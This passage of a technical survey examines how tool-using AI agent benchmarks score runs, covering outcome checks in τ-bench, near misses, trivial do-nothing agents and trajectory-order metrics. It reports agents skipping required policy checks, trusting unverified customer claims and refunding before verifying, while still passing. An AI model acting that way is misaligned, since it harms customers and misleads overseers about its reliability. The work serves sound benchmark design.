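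Comparing the whole database at least catches unwanted changes, whereas assertions cover only the conditions that someone thought to list. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an audit of benchmarks, reports this weakness in OSWorld, a test of computer use. An agent in OSWorld can take extra harmful actions that no check covers.

### How often does a skipped check still pass?

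*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counts near misses on the airline tasks, meaning runs that pass even though the agent skipped a check. In the main example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking time, and if the customer told the truth, the final database is still correct.

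The method builds on ToolGuard, an earlier system in which language models turn a written policy into program code. For each tool that changes the database, ToolGuard produces guard functions that test whether a call is allowed. The guard for a cancellation, for example, reads the reservation and compares its date with the current time. ToolGuard normally runs these functions to block bad calls, but Rabinovich and colleagues applied them to finished runs:

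1. Find each call in the trajectory that changed the database.
2. Run its guard functions with the same arguments.
3. Whenever a guard needs to read something, search the earlier part of the trajectory for that read, or for another read that supplied the same information.
4. If there is none, the agent lacked information it should have had.

If Q(m) is the set of reads in the guards for a call m, and RO(q) is the set of read-only calls that can supply the same information as q, then

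NM(m) is true ⇔ for some q ∈ Q(m), no call in RO(q) occurs before m

The run counts as a near miss if NM is true for one of its calls and the final database is still correct. An agent can satisfy the rule by looking up the information in any way. For example, a flight search that lists available flights works as well as a query about one flight's status. The agent can't rely on the customer's word alone. This is stricter than SafeActBench, which treats facts stated in the instruction as established.

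Six models attempted each of 50 tasks four times, or 200 runs per model. The tasks came from a corrected version of the benchmark.

| Model | Runs that failed (%) | Policy violations (%) | Runs that attempted a change | Near misses (% of all runs) | Near misses (% of runs that attempted a change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 48.0 | 12.0 | 98 | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.5 | 22.0 | 116 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
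| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9 | 20.5 | 85 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 39.9 | 18.2 | 93 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 61.1 | 20.7 | 144 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 27.0 | 19.5 | 97 | 7.0 | 14.4 |

The headline range of 8 to 17% comes from the last column. That column understates how often successful runs skipped a check, because its denominator includes failed runs, which cannot be near misses. This matters most for Qwen2.5-72b, which has the lowest rate in the table mainly because it attempted changes often and failed often. It succeeded in only about 78 of its 200 runs, and about 12 of those, or 16%, were near misses.

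Most near misses occurred when agents changed the flights in a reservation. They most often failed to check a flight's status, which they needed to do because the policy allows bookings only on flights marked "available". Rabinovich and colleagues added a tool for this check because the benchmark lacked one, but the rule was already in the policy, and agents could also have checked the status with a flight search. In other cases, agents relied on the payment method stored with the original booking without checking that it was still valid.

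To test the detector, one of the researchers hand-labeled about 400 runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2.5 and found near misses in 7% of each model's runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but 59 to 65% of the cases it flagged were false alarms, which would have raised the measured rates to 17 and 20%. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4's code for the main results. However, the test included only about 28 near misses, labeled by one person and drawn from two of the six agents. Any rule that ToolGuard translated wrongly would affect the counts for all six. The study also leaves out the rule that an agent must get the customer's confirmation before some changes, so it doesn't measure skipped approvals.

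*PolicyGuide* applied a similar test to individual calls. In an ordinary agent's successful runs, 25.4% of its changes to the airline database lacked a required earlier read, as did 47.6% of its changes in retail. These are shares of calls in passing runs, so they can't be compared with the 8 to 17%, but they suggest that the problem is not limited to the airline domain. The rate for telecom was zero for every system, which *PolicyGuide* attributes to the test no longer distinguishing between the systems.

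### An agent that does nothing

Outcome scoring can also pass an agent that does nothing. On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned immediately, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks.

The passes came from tasks in which the database should end up unchanged and the agent doesn't have to tell the customer any particular fact. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. An agent that never looks up the ticket gets the same score as one that reads it, applies the policy and explains the refusal.

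Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that printed all the data it had. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks. Some tasks require only a short piece of text, such as "4", and a large enough dump of data is bound to contain it. Benchmarks often reward consistency by reporting how many tasks an agent solves in all of k attempts, but this doesn't lower either agent's score, because each passes the same tasks every time.

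A GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that did nothing. Some later models did no better. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 models through one general-purpose harness, reports 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, 20% for o3 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. An agent that acts can fail tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, because it sometimes makes a change that the policy forbids.

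Doing nothing passes 19 of the 50 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27. The overall score doesn't show how many of the 19 are among those 27, so the model could have passed anywhere from 8 (if all 19 are) to 27 (if none are) of the 31 tasks that require action.

Premature completion can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the task. An agent that gives up early fails if it should have made a change for the customer, but passes if it should have refused. If a new version of a model gives up more readily, its gains on tasks that call for a refusal could offset its losses on tasks that call for a change. Under τ-bench's rule, most of the SafeActBench runs in which agents declined an action before finishing their investigation would presumably have passed.

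### Did later versions close the loophole?

In telecom, an agent that does nothing should fail. Every ordinary task begins with a fault, such as a phone without mobile data, and Barres and colleagues used a program to verify that the task stays unsolved until every step of the solution is complete. If the fault can't be fixed, the agent must transfer the customer to a human, and the score requires that call, according to *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the code. The scoring can catch agents that give up too early, which *Think Before You Act* identifies as the main failure in telecom.

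The airline rule has not changed. The tasks still include requests that the agent should refuse, such as one from a customer who insists that someone has already approved a forbidden cancellation. An agent that does nothing still passes such a task if it doesn't have to report any fact. There appears to be no published rerun of the do-nothing agent on the newer versions, so the share of tasks it would pass now is unknown.

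Much of the repair work has addressed a different problem, wrong answer keys. *SABER* (2025) produced the corrected tasks that Rabinovich and colleagues used, and Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, included fixes from outside contributors in τ³-bench in March 2026. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned-up set of the original airline tasks, some tasks were removed because their golden actions cancelled flights that the policy forbids cancelling, or issued certificates without the required preconditions. An agent that follows the policy fails such tasks because the answer key itself skips a prerequisite.

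Better answer keys don't help with the idle agent, but a simple change in reporting would. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark authors to publish a trivial agent's score next to the others. Benchmark authors could also report separate scores for tasks that need a change and tasks that need a refusal.

### One number, many causes

When a run fails, the score doesn't show why. If the expected refund is missing from the database, the agent may have forgotten it, given up after an error, issued it for the wrong order or run out of turns. A refund of $400 instead of $40 and a refund that should never have happened both count as a mismatch. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports the database and communication conditions separately, which at least distinguishes a wrong change from an omitted message.

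A failure may come from the simulated customer rather than the agent. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of conversations in the original retail domain, and critical errors in 12%. In telecom, where the customer's tools limit what it can do, the figures were 16% and 6%.

Error messages often don't reveal failures either. On the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues studied, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the run appeared normal but left the database in the wrong state.

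The models in the *Near-Miss* table also seem to fail in different ways. If the first two columns are both shares of all runs, as the layout suggests, policy violations account for a quarter of GPT-5-chat's failures and nine tenths of Gemini 3 Pro's. The exact split is uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives an overall share of about 25%, which matches only GPT-5-chat's figure.

A copy of the *τ-bench* code includes a separate program that uses a language model to label failed runs. Its labels are partly completed goal, wrong tool, wrong argument and unintended action. There is no label for a call made too early, and according to the instructions, the labels may be inaccurate.

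### Why score outcomes at all?

Benchmark authors have good reasons to score the result. The kettle refund has three correct orders, and a program that compared the agent's calls with a single reference trajectory would mark two of them wrong. The number of valid orders grows quickly with more independent steps, and an agent may also find a valid sequence that nobody anticipated. An outcome metric accepts all of these without a list. It also leaves little room for dispute, because two people who run the same comparison on the same database get the same answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this as a strength of τ-bench, and *Agent-Diff* (2026) defines success by the change in state for similar reasons.

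A final-state check can accept different routes to the expected result, but it doesn't accept other results that would be just as good. If either of two flights would suit the customer and the answer key lists only one, an agent that books the other will fail. τ-bench avoids this problem with customer instructions that allow only one correct result, which works in a simulation but leaves out many ordinary requests.

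The near misses may also reflect the choice of tasks rather than a flaw in outcome metrics. An agent that never checks the booking date passes only as long as customers tell the truth. If the benchmark included a second version of the task, in which the customer had actually booked the flight last month, the same agent would leave the database in the wrong state and fail. The 22 SafeActBench cases in which researchers changed a record to forbid the action worked this way. But someone has to write a second version for every check that matters. The ordinary violation rate can't replace these extra tasks, because Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relation between it and the near-miss rate. Of the six models, GPT-5-chat had the fewest violations and the most near misses.

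Pairs of tasks with different conditions can show that an agent tends to skip a check, but not whether it skipped the check in a particular run. This is why SOPBench, which also varies the conditions, adds a graph of required checks, and why Lin and colleagues don't accept a correct final state as sufficient. A shop reviewing yesterday's refunds has only one version of each, and a correct balance doesn't show whether the agent read the policy first.

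## Which measures of a trajectory separate order from arguments?

A trajectory metric scores the agent's calls, so it can detect a late policy check even when the shop's balance is right. Most compare the calls with a reference trajectory, but they differ in whether they compare the tools, their sequence, their arguments or some mixture. The kettle refund is small enough to score by hand under each metric. In its reference trajectory, A B C D E, the agent verifies the customer (A), finds the order (B), checks the policy (C), issues the refund (D) and notifies the customer (E).

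### Which tools, and with which arguments?

Tool-set F1 ignores both sequence and arguments. If Ŝ is the set of tools that the agent called and S* the set in the reference, then

precision = |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |Ŝ|

recall = |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |S*|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Irrelevant tools lower precision and missing tools lower recall. A set contains each tool only once, so a second refund changes nothing.

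*TRAJECT-BENCH* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports recall as trajectory inclusion, the share of reference tools that appear in the agent's trajectory. The definition of inclusion doesn't mention order, although the paper's introduction describes its trajectory metrics as testing order too. A separate measure, tool usage, scores arguments by comparing the agent's parameters with the reference ones.

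A single score can also cover both tools and arguments. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that pairs each agent call with at most one reference call. Depending on the setting, two calls can pair if they have the same tool name, if the agent's call contains at least the reference arguments, or only if all arguments are equal. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of agent calls, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of reference calls.

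How a program pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls can also affect the score. Suppose the reference has one search for "kettle" and another for "kettle" with a date, and extra arguments are allowed. The agent's dated search fits both reference searches, but its plain search fits only the first. If the program pairs the dated search with the first reference call it fits, the plain search has no match and a correct run loses marks. Arora and colleagues avoid this by finding the largest possible set of pairs. In their review of existing scoring code, three packages (BFCL, DeepEval and agentevals) used the first fit.

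### Comparing two sequences

Exact match is the strictest comparison. If the agent made calls c₁ … cₙ and the reference has calls r₁ … rₘ, then

exact match = 1[n = m and c_k = r_k for every k]

He and colleagues compare only tool names, so a wrong argument doesn't affect the score. A stricter version compares both names and arguments. Exact match is fair when each call needs the result of the one before, because only one order is possible. He and colleagues built their sequential tasks as chains like this. Exact match is unsuitable for the kettle refund, which has three correct orders.

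Edit distance gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. If d(i, j) is the distance between the first i calls of the agent and the first j of the reference, then

d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + 1[c_i ≠ r_j] }

with d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives a value between 0 and 1. The distance mixes omissions, extra calls and changes of order in one number, and it ignores arguments if the program compares only names.

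Liu and Li (2026), in *SkillGraph*, isolate order by looking only at tools that appear in both sequences. If there are q of these, they form q(q−1)/2 pairs. With s pairs in the same order as in the reference and d pairs reversed,

pairwise order accuracy = s / (q(q−1)/2)

Kendall's τ = (s − d) / (q(q−1)/2)

Kendall's τ compares two orderings and runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for full agreement. It doesn't depend on arguments, extra tools or missing tools. It gives every pair of tools the same weight, whether or not their order matters.

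Liu and Li add two local measures. Transition accuracy is the share of neighboring tool pairs in the reference for which the agent calls the second tool within two places after the first. First-tool accuracy records whether the agent's first call is right. It gives the wrong result for both the harmless swap (B A C D E), which fails, and the refund issued before the policy check (A B D C E), which passes.

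### Recording which calls may change places

A single sequence can't show which parts of its order are optional. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *M³-Bench*, a benchmark of tasks that combine images with tool use, therefore write the reference as a series of steps, each containing calls that can run at the same time. For the kettle this gives {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E}. Their program pairs calls to the same tool by similarity, using a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a vector. If pair u belongs to reference step a_u and to the agent's step b_u, then

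order consistency = 1 − (1/Q) · Σ 1[(a_u − a_v)(b_u − b_v) < 0]

where the sum runs over the Q combinations of two pairs that lie in different steps in both records. Since A and B share a reference step, the agent can make them in either order without losing credit.

Steps still carry less information than a dependency graph. The order B C A D E is also correct, because A, the identity check, only has to come before the refund. But this order puts A after C, which reverses two reference steps, so it scores 8/9, the same as an order that wrongly puts the refund before the policy check.

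Order consistency also misses dependent calls that the agent requests together. Suppose the agent's steps are {A, B}, {C, D}, {E}, so that it decides on the refund before it sees the result of the policy check. C and D now share a step, the formula leaves out that combination, and the score is 1. Zhou and colleagues have a second measure for this:

merge purity = 1 − H(G | P) / log g

H(G | P) is the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about a call's reference step once its step in the agent's trajectory is known, and g is the number of reference steps with at least one match. If every match counts equally, the example scores 0.8. Arora and colleagues instead report the share of the agent's turns with two or more matched calls in which those calls all come from a single reference turn. The example has two such turns and one qualifies, so it scores 0.5.

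Another approach records which tools may directly follow which. *GRAFT* reports the edge legality rate of a plan of K tools:

edge legality = (1/(K−1)) · Σ 1[the graph has an arrow from c_k to c_{k+1}]

with the sum over k from 1 to K−1. An arrow in such a graph means "may come next", whereas an arrow in a dependency graph means "must come first". In the kettle's three correct orders, A may follow B directly, although A doesn't depend on B.

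Edge legality checks only adjacent calls, so it can miss a skipped prerequisite. The sequence B C D E never verifies the customer's identity, yet its edge legality is 1 because each of its transitions also occurs in a correct run.

### Milestones and minefields

ToolSandbox scores a run against a graph of events. Lu and colleagues call the events that must happen milestones, and arrows between them show which must come first. A milestone can be a call with particular arguments or a condition on the simulated phone's data. The texting task has four milestones: cellular service is on, the agent has searched the contacts, it has called the messaging tool, and the right message is in the database.

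The scoring program assigns each milestone to a moment in the run, in an order that respects the arrows, and looks for the assignment with the highest average similarity. With m milestones v₁ … v_m,

score = max_f (1/m) · Σ sim(v_i, f(v_i)) · 1[minefield score = 0]

where f assigns the moments and sim lies between 0 and 1. Settings have to match exactly, while the text of a message earns partial credit for overlapping words. The program combines these comparisons with a geometric mean, so one complete mismatch can bring the similarity for a milestone to 0.

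Minefields are events that must not happen, and any match with one reduces the whole score to 0. Lu and colleagues use them mainly for impossible tasks, such as the one in which GPT-4 invented a timestamp. In a kettle task where the purchase doesn't qualify for a refund, any refund would be a natural minefield. Minefields made of several events are poorly suited to forbidding a sequence, because any nonzero average match triggers the penalty, even if only one of the events occurred.

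A milestone can, however, refer to another milestone. One such test checks that a database did not change between two events, which could show that no refund went out before the policy check. Another checks whether the agent passed on a value it received, by inserting the result of an earlier call into the expected arguments of a later one.

### The five refunds, scored

A direct check against the dependency graph needs no reference sequence. If E is the set of arrows, then

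violations = Σ_t Σ_{(i→c_t) ∈ E} 1[the agent did not call i before step t]

The check counts the missing prerequisites of every call that the agent made. It ignores arguments, unnecessary calls and required calls that never happened.

The correct run A B C D E gets a perfect score on every measure below. Higher scores are better, except for edit distance and violations.

| Measure | Harmless swap: B A C D E | Refund before policy check: A B D C E | Wrong amount: A B C D E | Double refund: A B C D D E | Stops early: A B C D |
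|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, names | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match, names and arguments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool-set F1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Inclusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Call F1, exact arguments | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Edit distance, names | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise order accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
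| Transition accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Edge legality | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Order consistency × recall | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Milestone score | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Dependency violations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table depends on a few assumptions. The order measures use the first call to each tool. Edge legality uses the transitions that occur in the three correct orders. Zhou and colleagues weight order consistency by recall, and their sentence encoder presumably pairs a $400 refund with a $40 one. The milestone graph has one milestone per call, requires exact arguments, has the same arrows as the dependency graph and has no minefields.

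Exact match on call names passes the run with the wrong amount and fails the run that harmlessly swaps two calls. Comparing arguments as well catches the wrong amount, but then all five runs get the same failing result, including the one that made no error.

The measures in the table that compare only sets or single sequences score the harmless swap the same as the refund issued before the policy check. Tool-set F1 is 1 for both because the same tools appear. Kendall's τ is 0.8 for both because each run reverses one pair in ten, and the formula weights the pairs A, B and C, D equally. Edit distance ranks the harmless swap as worse than the double refund.

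The four measures that separate order errors from argument errors use information about which changes of order are acceptable. Edge legality and order consistency use only part of this information, so they fail on the sequences B C D E and B C A D E. The milestone score uses the whole graph but gives 0.8 to three different errors. Separate counts are more useful for finding out what went wrong, because violations and call F1 together give each of the five runs a different result.

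### Who writes the graph?

The dependency check is only as good as its graph, which someone has to design. For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote the milestones and a second tested them by doing the tasks in the agent's place. At least four rounds of trials with model agents followed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which makes the benchmark hard to enlarge.

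If the graph has too many arrows, correct runs fail the dependency check. Adding A → B to the kettle's graph leaves A B C D E as the only acceptable order, so the check is as strict as comparing against one sequence. Automatically built graphs are prone to this. Liu and Li derive theirs from 49,831 successful trajectories by drawing an arrow whenever one tool directly follows another. They caution that an arrow doesn't prove data passed between the tools. If most agents happened to verify customers before looking up their orders, the graph would have an arrow from verification to lookup even if the lookup didn't depend on it.

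A graph with too few arrows accepts wrong runs. Removing C → D from the kettle's graph increases the number of acceptable orders from three to seven, and all four new ones put the policy check after the refund. A graph built only from data dependencies would contain just B → C, B → D and D → E, and it would accept 15 orders, 12 of them wrong. He and colleagues construct such a graph for their benchmark, with an arrow wherever one tool's output can serve as another's input. That works for their chains of lookups but would miss a policy prerequisite.

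A plain graph can't express some prerequisites, such as a choice between two identity checks, though SOPBench's action graph can. The effect of an earlier call also may no longer hold. If a session expires between login and refund, the graph shows no violation. If a customer returns two kettles from separate orders, a measure that matches only tool names will accept one policy check for both refunds. The graph needs a separate policy check and refund for each order.

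If there are only a few correct sequences, as with the kettle, a list of them can replace the graph. Arora and colleagues' library accepts several reference sequences and scores the run against whichever fits best. They describe the resulting score as optimistic because the library chooses the reference after the run.

### Where did the value come from?

A skipped lookup can look like a wrong argument, as in the run that used the invented order number 7741. Comparing values shows only that 7741 should have been 3052. *ToolLIFT* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to plan tool calls, also records where each argument comes from, representing it as either a direct value from the user's request or a reference to the output of an earlier call.

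Their training reward first checks whether the type of source is right:

r(v̂, v*) = 0 if v̂ and v* have different source types

r(v̂, v*) = 1[v̂ = v*] if the correct argument is a reference

r(v̂, v*) = ROUGE-L(v̂, v*) if the correct argument is a direct value

ROUGE-L gives partial credit for words that two texts share in the same order. The reward gives no credit for a direct value, whether 7741 or 3052, where the plan should refer to the lookup. It therefore treats even a correct guess as an error, as SafeActBench does.

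The same representation supports two simple measures. Call each required reference a link from an earlier call to an argument of a later one. If L is the set of links in the agent's plan and L* the set in the reference, then

dependency-link F1 = 2 · |L ∩ L*| / (|L| + |L*|)

argument-source error rate = arguments with a wrong source / all arguments compared

The kettle refund has four links. The policy check takes the order number from the lookup, the refund takes the order number and the price from the lookup, and the message takes the refund's identifier. If the agent types in $400 instead of using the price from the lookup, only three links remain. Link F1 falls to 6/7, or 0.86, and one of the four linked arguments has the wrong source. But if the agent takes the wrong field from the right lookup, both measures still give perfect scores unless a link also specifies the field.

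Link F1 stays at 1 if the refund comes before the policy check, because no value passes from the check to the refund. It can identify a missing data dependency behind a wrong argument but can't detect a skipped approval.

You et al. only indirectly train the model to order the plan's steps. Their reward for the overall workflow compares how often each kind of function appears and excludes order by design, since many tasks have several correct orders. Order affects training through the rule that a reference can point only to an earlier call.

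### Errors that disappear before scoring

Some scoring programs remove calls before comparing the trajectory with the reference. Qian and colleagues drop failed calls in CostBench before they calculate edit distance. Suppose an agent searches for hotels, tries the second filter too early, gets an error, and then applies the first filter, the second filter and the final selection. The full trajectory is one deletion away from the reference, but removing the failed call reduces the distance to 0, the same as for an agent that never made the error.

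Leaving rejected calls out of edit distance makes sense for comparing the successful paths that agents found, since those calls changed nothing. But it makes edit distance useless for counting visible ordering errors, which CostBench reports separately as inaccessible calls. The benchmark's completion rate also hides errors, because it leaves out runs that never reached the goal.

Liu and Li remove repeated calls to the same tool from their trajectories, reasoning that repetition adds no information about dependencies. That may be true when the aim is to learn a typical order, but removing repeated calls would also hide errors such as a double refund.

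ToolSandbox keeps every call, but its search for the best assignment can leave one out. Suppose an agent issues a refund, checks the policy and then issues the refund again, giving the sequence A B D C D E. The program can assign the refund milestone to the second refund and give a full score of 1. Lu and colleagues intend this leniency for cases such as a text message that fails and then succeeds on the second try. If the refund tool pays every time, however, the customer gets $80, and the score stays at 1 unless a milestone or minefield covers the extra payment. The dependency check flags the first refund because it examines every call.

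### Do order and argument scores diverge in practice?

The clearest published case involves programs that recommend tools but never call them. Liu and Li compared several ways to order the same recommended tools on 50 tasks from the benchmark API-Bank. Two methods had the same tool-set F1 of 0.803, but one had a Kendall's τ of −0.333 and the other +0.613. The method with the negative τ ordered tools partly by how closely their descriptions resembled the request. For "I want to convert dollars to euros", this puts the conversion tool first, although the agent has to retrieve the list of supported currencies before converting.

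The published averages understate the difference in order, because Liu and Li set both pairwise order accuracy and τ to 0 when a task has fewer than two correct tools to compare. The averages imply that this happened in 16 of the 50 tasks. In the other 34, the weaker method put about 25% of pairs in the right order and the stronger one about 95%. On their larger test, drawn from ToolBench, the best τ was only 0.096, but roughly four fifths of the tasks had too few correct tools to compare. In the rest, about 72% of pairs were in the right order.

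*M³-Bench* reports order and argument scores for the same agents. It has 211 reference trajectories, with an average of about three steps and six calls. Zhou and colleagues multiply order consistency by recall so that an agent can't score well by matching a few easy calls, and the argument scores appear to include the same factor. Dividing by recall gives a rough idea of how the agents did on the calls that matched:

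| Model | Recall | Argument similarity | Order consistency | Arguments ÷ recall | Order ÷ recall | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.627 | 0.583 | 0.290 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 3.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.501 | 0.433 | 0.249 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 3.04 |
| Grok 4 | 0.465 | 0.408 | 0.177 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 3.21 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.395 | 0.354 | 0.127 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 2.74 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.193 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.80 |

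Most of these models have adjusted order scores below the roughly 50% that a random order would get, probably because many runs had no calls in different steps to compare and received a 0. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged less than one step per task, and an agent that makes all its calls in one step can't put two steps in the wrong order. The low scores therefore don't show that agents reversed half of their dependencies. Argument similarity probably overstates how accurate the agents' arguments were, because it averages only closely matching calls, and a sentence encoder may represent $40 and $400 almost identically.

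In *TRAJECT-BENCH*, the choice of measure changes which model looks better. The scores are for sequential tasks, in which each tool needs an earlier tool's output:

| Model | Exact match, names | Inclusion | Tool usage (arguments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.811 |
| Claude-4 | 0.819 | 0.832 | 0.775 |
| Claude-3.7 | 0.583 | 0.724 | 0.584 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.694 |

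Claude-3.7 beat gpt-oss-120b at reproducing the sequence of tools but did worse on arguments. However, the two scores probably cover different sets of calls. For gpt-oss-120b, the argument score (tool usage) is higher than the inclusion score, which would be impossible if tool usage were the share of all required calls with correct arguments. He et al. apparently score arguments for only some calls, perhaps those to correctly chosen tools.

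Inclusion also puts an upper limit on how much of the failure can come from order alone. A run with every required tool in the wrong order gets full marks for inclusion but fails exact match. If inclusion is an average over tasks, the share of such runs can't be larger than the gap between the two scores. That gap is 1.3 percentage points for Claude-4, at most 2.4 points for seven of the ten models tested, and between 8 and 14 points for the other three. The gaps also include runs with unnecessary extra tools.

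When the stronger models failed to reproduce a chain, they had usually left out a required tool. Omitting a lookup that later calls needed is still an ordering error, but Kendall's τ would not reflect it because τ compares only tools that appear in both sequences.

A method can also score high on local order and still produce poor plans. In *GRAFT*'s experiments, a method called GNN4Plan could choose only tools that the graph allowed next, so its edge legality was 1.00 on every dataset. But its plans exactly matched the reference in only 6.4 to 37.7% of cases.

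## Do published error labels separate ordering errors from argument errors?

Many papers sort failures into categories, such as "wrong parameter" or "incorrect sequence", and report how common each one is. It is hard to tell from these labels whether agents have more trouble with order or with arguments, because few taxonomies have a label that covers every ordering error. Depending on its rules, a paper may also count a run with both kinds of error as one, the other or both.

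The taxonomies come from different tests. *TOOLSCAN* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) classifies the errors of older models that answered questions on subjects such as films, patents and travel by calling APIs. *ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to spot an assistant's mistakes with tools during a conversation. *Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that run fixed procedures for a mobile phone network. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models call a tool when they need one and then use its result. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* covers agents whose users are vague, impatient or contradictory, and *Agent-Diff* covers agents that work with office software.

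| Taxonomy | Labels | Label for ordering errors | One label per failure? | What decides when two labels fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokane and colleagues | 7 | None | No | Each error type has its own score |
| Hamad and colleagues | 8 | Premature Invocation, but only when information from the user is missing | Yes | The "primary" error counts |
| Garigipati and colleagues | 5 | Wrong Order, but only when every required tool appears | Apparently | Wrong Tool overrides Duplicate Tool; other overlaps have no stated rule |
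| *Beyond Ideal Instruction* | 5 | Incorrect Tool Sequence | Yes | The first matching rule in a fixed list |
| *Agent-Diff* | 31 | Dependency ordering, but the published rates only cover a larger group | No | Each label gets its own yes or no |
| *ToolFailBench* | 4 | None | Apparently | Majority vote of a rule-based program and two LLM judges |

Two benchmarks from earlier sections also differ in how many labels a failure can get. Choi and colleagues gave a failed run every label that applied, while Maekawa and colleagues gave a failing call only the first that matched.

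### Taxonomies without a label for order

Kokane and colleagues use seven labels: Insufficient API Calls, Repeated API Calls, Incorrect Function Name, Invalid Format, and three for arguments with an incorrect name, type or value. A missing required argument counts as an incorrect value.

Their benchmark has 150 queries, and human annotators recorded several acceptable trajectories for each. For insufficient calls and incorrect values, the program compares the agent's run with all of these and keeps the comparison with the fewest errors. If G is the set of acceptable trajectories, e_g the number of errors relative to trajectory g, and N the maximum number of steps, then the score for a query is

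1 − min_{g∈G} e_g / N

A score of 1 means no errors. GPT-4 averaged 0.84 for insufficient calls, 0.94 for argument values and 1.00 for repeated calls. Most of the other models also had trouble making enough calls.

Kokane and colleagues give two reasons for insufficient API calls. GPT models often answered the first question in a query and stopped. Models also confused similar APIs, such as choosing a patent search by title when the query called for a search by title and date. A skipped lookup would also count as an insufficient call under the definition, so the label mixes ordering errors with these two failures. If an agent makes all the right calls in the wrong order, none of the seven labels fits.

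The labels also overlap. Mixtral-8x7B scored between 0.10 and 0.20 on all seven labels. Taken at face value, these scores mean that about 90% of its calls had an invalid format and 80% had an invented function name, so many calls must have counted under both.

*ToolFailBench* separates two failures that the other taxonomies tend to combine. Tool-Skip means the model didn't call a tool it needed, so it would fit an agent that never checks the refund policy. Result-Ignore means the model called the tool but disregarded the result, so it would fit an agent that reads a refusal and pays the refund anyway. The other two labels are Output-Fabrication and Unnecessary-Tool-Use.

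Soni ran 19 models on 1,000 tasks. Of these, 750 required a tool that returned an answer contradicting a plausible guess, and 250 required no tool. The best model used tools cleanly in 86.33% of cases. Models ignored tool results far more often in finance (a median of 12.24%) than in cybersecurity (0.68%), perhaps because they could already estimate a company's share price. These medians exclude two Llama models that called tools almost regardless of the task.

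Each *ToolFailBench* task has a single turn, with one decision about a tool and one final answer. *ToolFailBench* acknowledges that this leaves out chains of tools. A skipped call can spoil the answer to the user, but no later call depends on it. The benchmark therefore measures the tendency to skip calls, which causes some ordering errors, but it contains no multi-step ordering errors.

### Wrong order, but only when nothing is missing

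Garigipati and colleagues define a procedure as an ordered list of tools. A run is correct if the agent calls the same number of tools and the same tool at every position. For runs that fail, they use five labels:

- Wrong Tool: the agent calls a tool outside the procedure, gets a tool's name wrong, or passes wrong parameters to the right tool.
- Duplicate Tool: the agent repeats a valid tool without making progress.
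- Premature Stop: the agent makes the first few calls correctly and then ends the run.
- Wrong Order: the agent calls every required tool, but in a different sequence.
- No Tool Calls: the agent calls nothing.

The Wrong Tool label includes wrong parameters, so it merges argument errors with errors of tool choice. But the definition of a correct run, as written, compares only tools, so a run with the right tools and a wrong parameter counts as correct and never receives a label. Garigipati and colleagues may have checked parameters in practice.

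The definition of Wrong Order has a larger effect. Suppose the procedure is A B C D E, as in the kettle refund, and the agent skips C, the policy check, and runs A B D E. This run doesn't qualify as Wrong Order because C is missing. It isn't a Premature Stop because the agent didn't just stop after a correct beginning. None of the other three definitions clearly fits, although skipping a required check and acting anyway is the central ordering error.

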